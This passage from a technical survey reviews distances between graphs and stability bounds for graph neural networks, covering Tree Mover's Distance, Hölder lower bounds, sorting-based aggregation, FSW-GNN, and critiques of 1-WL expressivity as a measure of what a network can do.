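The colour-tree weights describe one trained network. Other distances between graphs depend only on the graphs, and theorems about them limit how much a network can enlarge or shrink structural differences. *Tree Mover's Distance* (Chuang and Jegelka, 2022) defines such a distance from the patterns. The distance between two patterns is the sum of two terms. The first is the difference between their roots' features, and the second is the smallest total distance over all matchings of their branches, multiplied by a weight for the level. The same rule gives the distance between two branches. Branches without a partner are matched with a blank tree, a single node whose features are all zero. The distance between two graphs is the smallest total distance over all matchings of their vertices' patterns.

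When all features and level weights equal 1, the distance between two patterns is the number of nodes to add or remove to turn one into the other, as in the tree edit distance of Schulz and colleagues. At height 2, vertex 3 is at distance 2 from the star's centre, and the end of the tail is at distance 0 from a leaf. Vertices 1 and 2 are each at distance 3 from the other leaves, because their patterns have one extra branch with three nodes. The Tree Mover's Distance between the two graphs is the sum of these distances, $2+0+3+3=8$.

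For a GIN with $L$ layers and output $h(G)$, Chuang and Jegelka prove that, with suitable level weights,

$$\lvert h(G)-h(H)\rvert\le K_1K_2\cdots K_{L+1}\cdot \mathrm{TMD}(G,H).$$

Each $K_l$ is a Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which one of the network's MLPs can stretch a distance. The last one belongs to the MLP after the readout. Because the inequality gives only an upper bound, it prevents similar graphs from getting very different outputs but allows very different graphs to get the same one. For example, a network that gives every graph the same output satisfies the bound.

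On MUTAG, the differences between the outputs of trained GINs correlated strongly with this distance. But Negishi and colleagues found that training did not consistently bring embedding distances closer to the Tree Mover's Distance or to three other structural distances, and that closeness to these distances did not explain good performance. On Lipophilicity, networks that deviated more from the structural distance had lower test errors. This held for all four distances and both readouts, with rank correlations between −0.53 and −0.85. Negishi and colleagues describe the correlations as neither strong nor consistent, which fits the five data sets as a whole but understates the Lipophilicity result.

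Both findings can be true. Larger graphs usually have larger Tree Mover's Distances between them and larger readout sums, which may produce a correlation over random pairs. Among graphs of similar size, the target may still determine which ones the network places close together.

*Fine-grained Expressivity of Graph Neural Networks* (Böker, Levie and colleagues, 2023) develops a graded version of 1-WL for graphons, which describe the limits of growing dense graphs. It relates the outputs of message-passing networks to a "tree distance" and to homomorphism counts from trees. According to *On the Hölder Stability of Multiset and Graph Neural Networks* (Davidson and Dym, 2024), these results bound output differences from above and below, but without a rate. When the distance is non-zero, the outputs must differ, but the difference may shrink extremely fast as the distance does. The results also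 cover only graphs without vertex features, and they are of limited use for molecules, whose edge density falls towards zero as the molecules grow.

Sverdlov (2026), in *Improving fine-grained expressivity of graph neural networks*, uses a distance based on soft matching, in which each vertex may be divided among several vertices of the other graph. If $A$ and $B$ are the adjacency matrices of two graphs with $n$ vertices each, and $S$ holds the shares, the structural part of the distance is

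$$\min_S\ \lVert AS-SB\rVert_1,$$

where $S$ has non-negative entries and all its rows and columns add up to $1/n$. Further terms compare the sizes of the graphs and the features of matched vertices. For the ring of six and the pair of triangles, one can give every entry of $S$ the value $1/36$. Every vertex has two neighbours, so all entries of $AS$ and $SB$ are $2/36$ and the distance is 0. In general, the full distance is 0 exactly when two graphs are 1-WL-equivalent.

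### How small the gap can become

An upper bound cannot rule out embeddings that are too close together to be useful. Davidson and Dym study lower bounds of the form

$$c\,d(G,H)^{\alpha}\le\lVert h_G-h_H\rVert,\qquad c>0.$$

The exponent $\alpha$ is called a lower Hölder exponent. Halving a small distance between graphs halves the guaranteed gap between their embeddings when $\alpha=1$ and divides it by four when $\alpha=2$. ReLU sums of fixed size always merge some multisets, so Davidson and Dym require the bound to hold only on average over random weights, such as those a network has before training.

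The multisets $\{\!\{-\delta,\delta\}\!\}$ and $\{\!\{-2\delta,2\delta\}\!\}$ show how summing can shrink the distance between multisets. Suppose a layer subtracts a random number $b$ from each element, applies ReLU and adds the results. If $b$ is above $2\delta$, both sums are zero. If $b$ is below $-2\delta$, ReLU changes nothing and the sums are equal. The sums can differ only if $b$ falls between these values, which happens with probability proportional to $\delta$. They then differ by about $\delta$, so the average squared difference is proportional to $\delta\cdot\delta^2$ and the root-mean-square difference is proportional to $\delta^{3/2}$.

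Smooth activations can leave a much smaller gap between multisets. For example, $\{\!\{1,5,6\}\!\}$ and $\{\!\{2,3,7\}\!\}$ have equal sums and equal sums of squares. If we multiply all their elements by a small $\delta$, apply a smooth function $f$ and add up the results, the two totals differ by only about $6f'''(0)\,\delta^3$. With $n$ elements in each multiset, the exponent can reach $n$. In a wide layer, ReLU may therefore leave a larger and more useful gap than an analytic activation, which reverses the earlier comparison between activation functions.

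The loss can grow with depth. For networks with $K$ layers, Davidson and Dym prove that the exponent is at least $1+\frac{K+1}{2}$ with ReLU sums and at least $2^{K+1}$ with smooth ones. For three layers, these bounds are 3 and 16. Ignoring constant factors, graphs at distance 0.1 may in the worst case have embeddings about $10^{-3}$ apart with ReLU sums and about $10^{-16}$ apart with smooth ones, which is too small a gap for a classifier to use.

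Davidson and Dym also built networks that avoid this loss by sorting. Each aggregation projects the neighbours' vectors onto a line, sorts the results and takes a weighted sum of the sorted list. Averaged over random weights, these networks have an exponent of 1 at any depth. Davidson and Dym tested them on pairs of trees that 1-WL separates but whose differences almost vanish in a sum. GIN, GCN and GAT achieved 50% accuracy, the same as guessing, while the sorting network achieved 100%. On ordinary data its advantage over GIN was small, with 91.0% against 89.4% on MUTAG and 83.6% against 82.7% on NCI1. Both leads are smaller than the variation between test folds, so such pairs are probably uncommon in these datasets.

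Sverdlov gives a guarantee that holds for almost every choice of weights rather than on average. His network, FSW-GNN, also projects and sorts the neighbours' vectors, then describes the sorted values by their frequency components. If the graphs have at most $N$ vertices and their features stay within a bounded range, a wide enough version with $N$ layers keeps embedding distances between two fixed multiples of the soft-matching distance. On three tasks that require passing information between distant vertices, it was always right for distances of up to 15 steps, while the other networks failed at shorter distances. Its accuracy fell beyond about 20 steps.

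| Result | Distance between graphs | Bound on the difference in outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Chuang and Jegelka | Tree Mover's Distance | from above, for GIN |
| Böker and colleagues | tree distance | from above and below, without a rate |
| Davidson and Dym | Tree Mover's Distance | from above for all weights; for sorting networks, also from below on average |
| Sverdlov | soft-matching distance | from above and below, in proportion, for almost all weights of FSW-GNN |

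None of these bounds prevents training from merging patterns. The lower constant in Sverdlov's guarantee depends on the weights, and training can make it as small as the task allows.

### Is 1-WL a good measure of a network?

Subramonian and colleagues argue that comparison with 1-WL is a poor measure of what practitioners want from a network. They surveyed 18 people who work on graph learning. In response to an open-ended question, 13 defined expressive power as the ability to tell non-isomorphic graphs apart, which is close to what the comparison measures. But when asked directly whether the term also includes giving similar graphs proportionately similar embeddings, ten said yes and eight said no. The sample is too small to represent the field, but it shows that people use the term in different senses.

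A further objection is that the comparison usually ignores the number of layers, their width and the learned weights. To see what training produces, Subramonian and colleagues measured the similarity between pairs of graphs in two ways, using GIN embeddings and using the colour counts from the Weisfeiler-Lehman subtree kernel. On almost all the benchmarks, embedding similarity better predicted whether two graphs had the same class. This agrees with Negishi and colleagues' finding that trained networks arrange graphs by target.

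Another of their arguments is weaker. They grouped graphs with the same colour counts and found that these groups shared almost no information with the classes, according to a measure that corrects for chance. But most groups contained a single graph, and any division into single graphs scores near zero on this measure, even if the graphs' structure fully determines their classes. The result shows that 1-WL divides the data very finely, not that its colours are irrelevant to the classes.

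The main argument for keeping 1-WL is that it identifies tasks that message passing cannot solve. Subramonian and colleagues describe a task in which $m$ graphs with the same colour counts all have different labels. They put the accuracy of any message-passing network at 0%, but a network that gives all $m$ graphs the same label can get one of them right, so the limit is $1/m$. For decalin and bicyclopentyl, the network can get at most one of the two right, however long it is trained. No benchmark score could establish this limit for all possible weights. 1-WL is therefore useful for ruling out a type of network before training, but not for ranking networks already trained.

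### Distinguishing power and generalisation

Survey respondents rated generalisation 5.0 out of 6 in priority and expressive power 4.2. The two can conflict. If a network gives every graph its own embedding without placing similar graphs together, the classifier must learn each graph's label separately. Subramonian and colleagues observe that such a classifier needs a complicated boundary even when many of the graphs share a label. Merging patterns that have the same effect on the target simplifies the boundary and lets one training example inform predictions about many other graphs.

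Theory can say more about what happens when the test graphs differ from the training graphs. Chuang and Jegelka combine their upper bound with an earlier theorem to get

$$\text{test error}\le\text{training error}+2K\,W+\lambda,$$

where both errors are averages over the whole source of graphs. Here $K$ is the network's Lipschitz constant, $W$ is the average Tree Mover's Distance over which one must move the training graphs to turn them into the test graphs, and $\lambda$ is the lowest combined error that a single model can achieve on both. One can estimate $W$ before knowing any of the test labels.

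They tested whether this distance predicts losses in accuracy. The PTC data set records whether compounds cause cancer in male and female rats and mice. They trained a GIN on one of these four groups and tested it on the others. The correlation between the distance and the loss of accuracy was 0.71, compared with 0.49 for the Wasserstein kernel's distance. On proteins sorted by size into eight sets, the correlation was 0.97 for networks trained on the largest graphs and 0.83 for those trained on the smallest. These correlations come from only a few groups, but they suggest that networks become less reliable as the subtree patterns in new graphs differ more from those in the training data.

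The bound may be too loose to predict an error rate, because $K$ is a product over layers and can be very large. Negishi and colleagues object that such bounds depend on assumptions about Lipschitz constants, or about a minimum gap between classes, that often fail in practice. Reducing $K$ tightens the bound, but it also limits how far apart the network can place two graphs that differ by a single atom, even when that atom determines the class.
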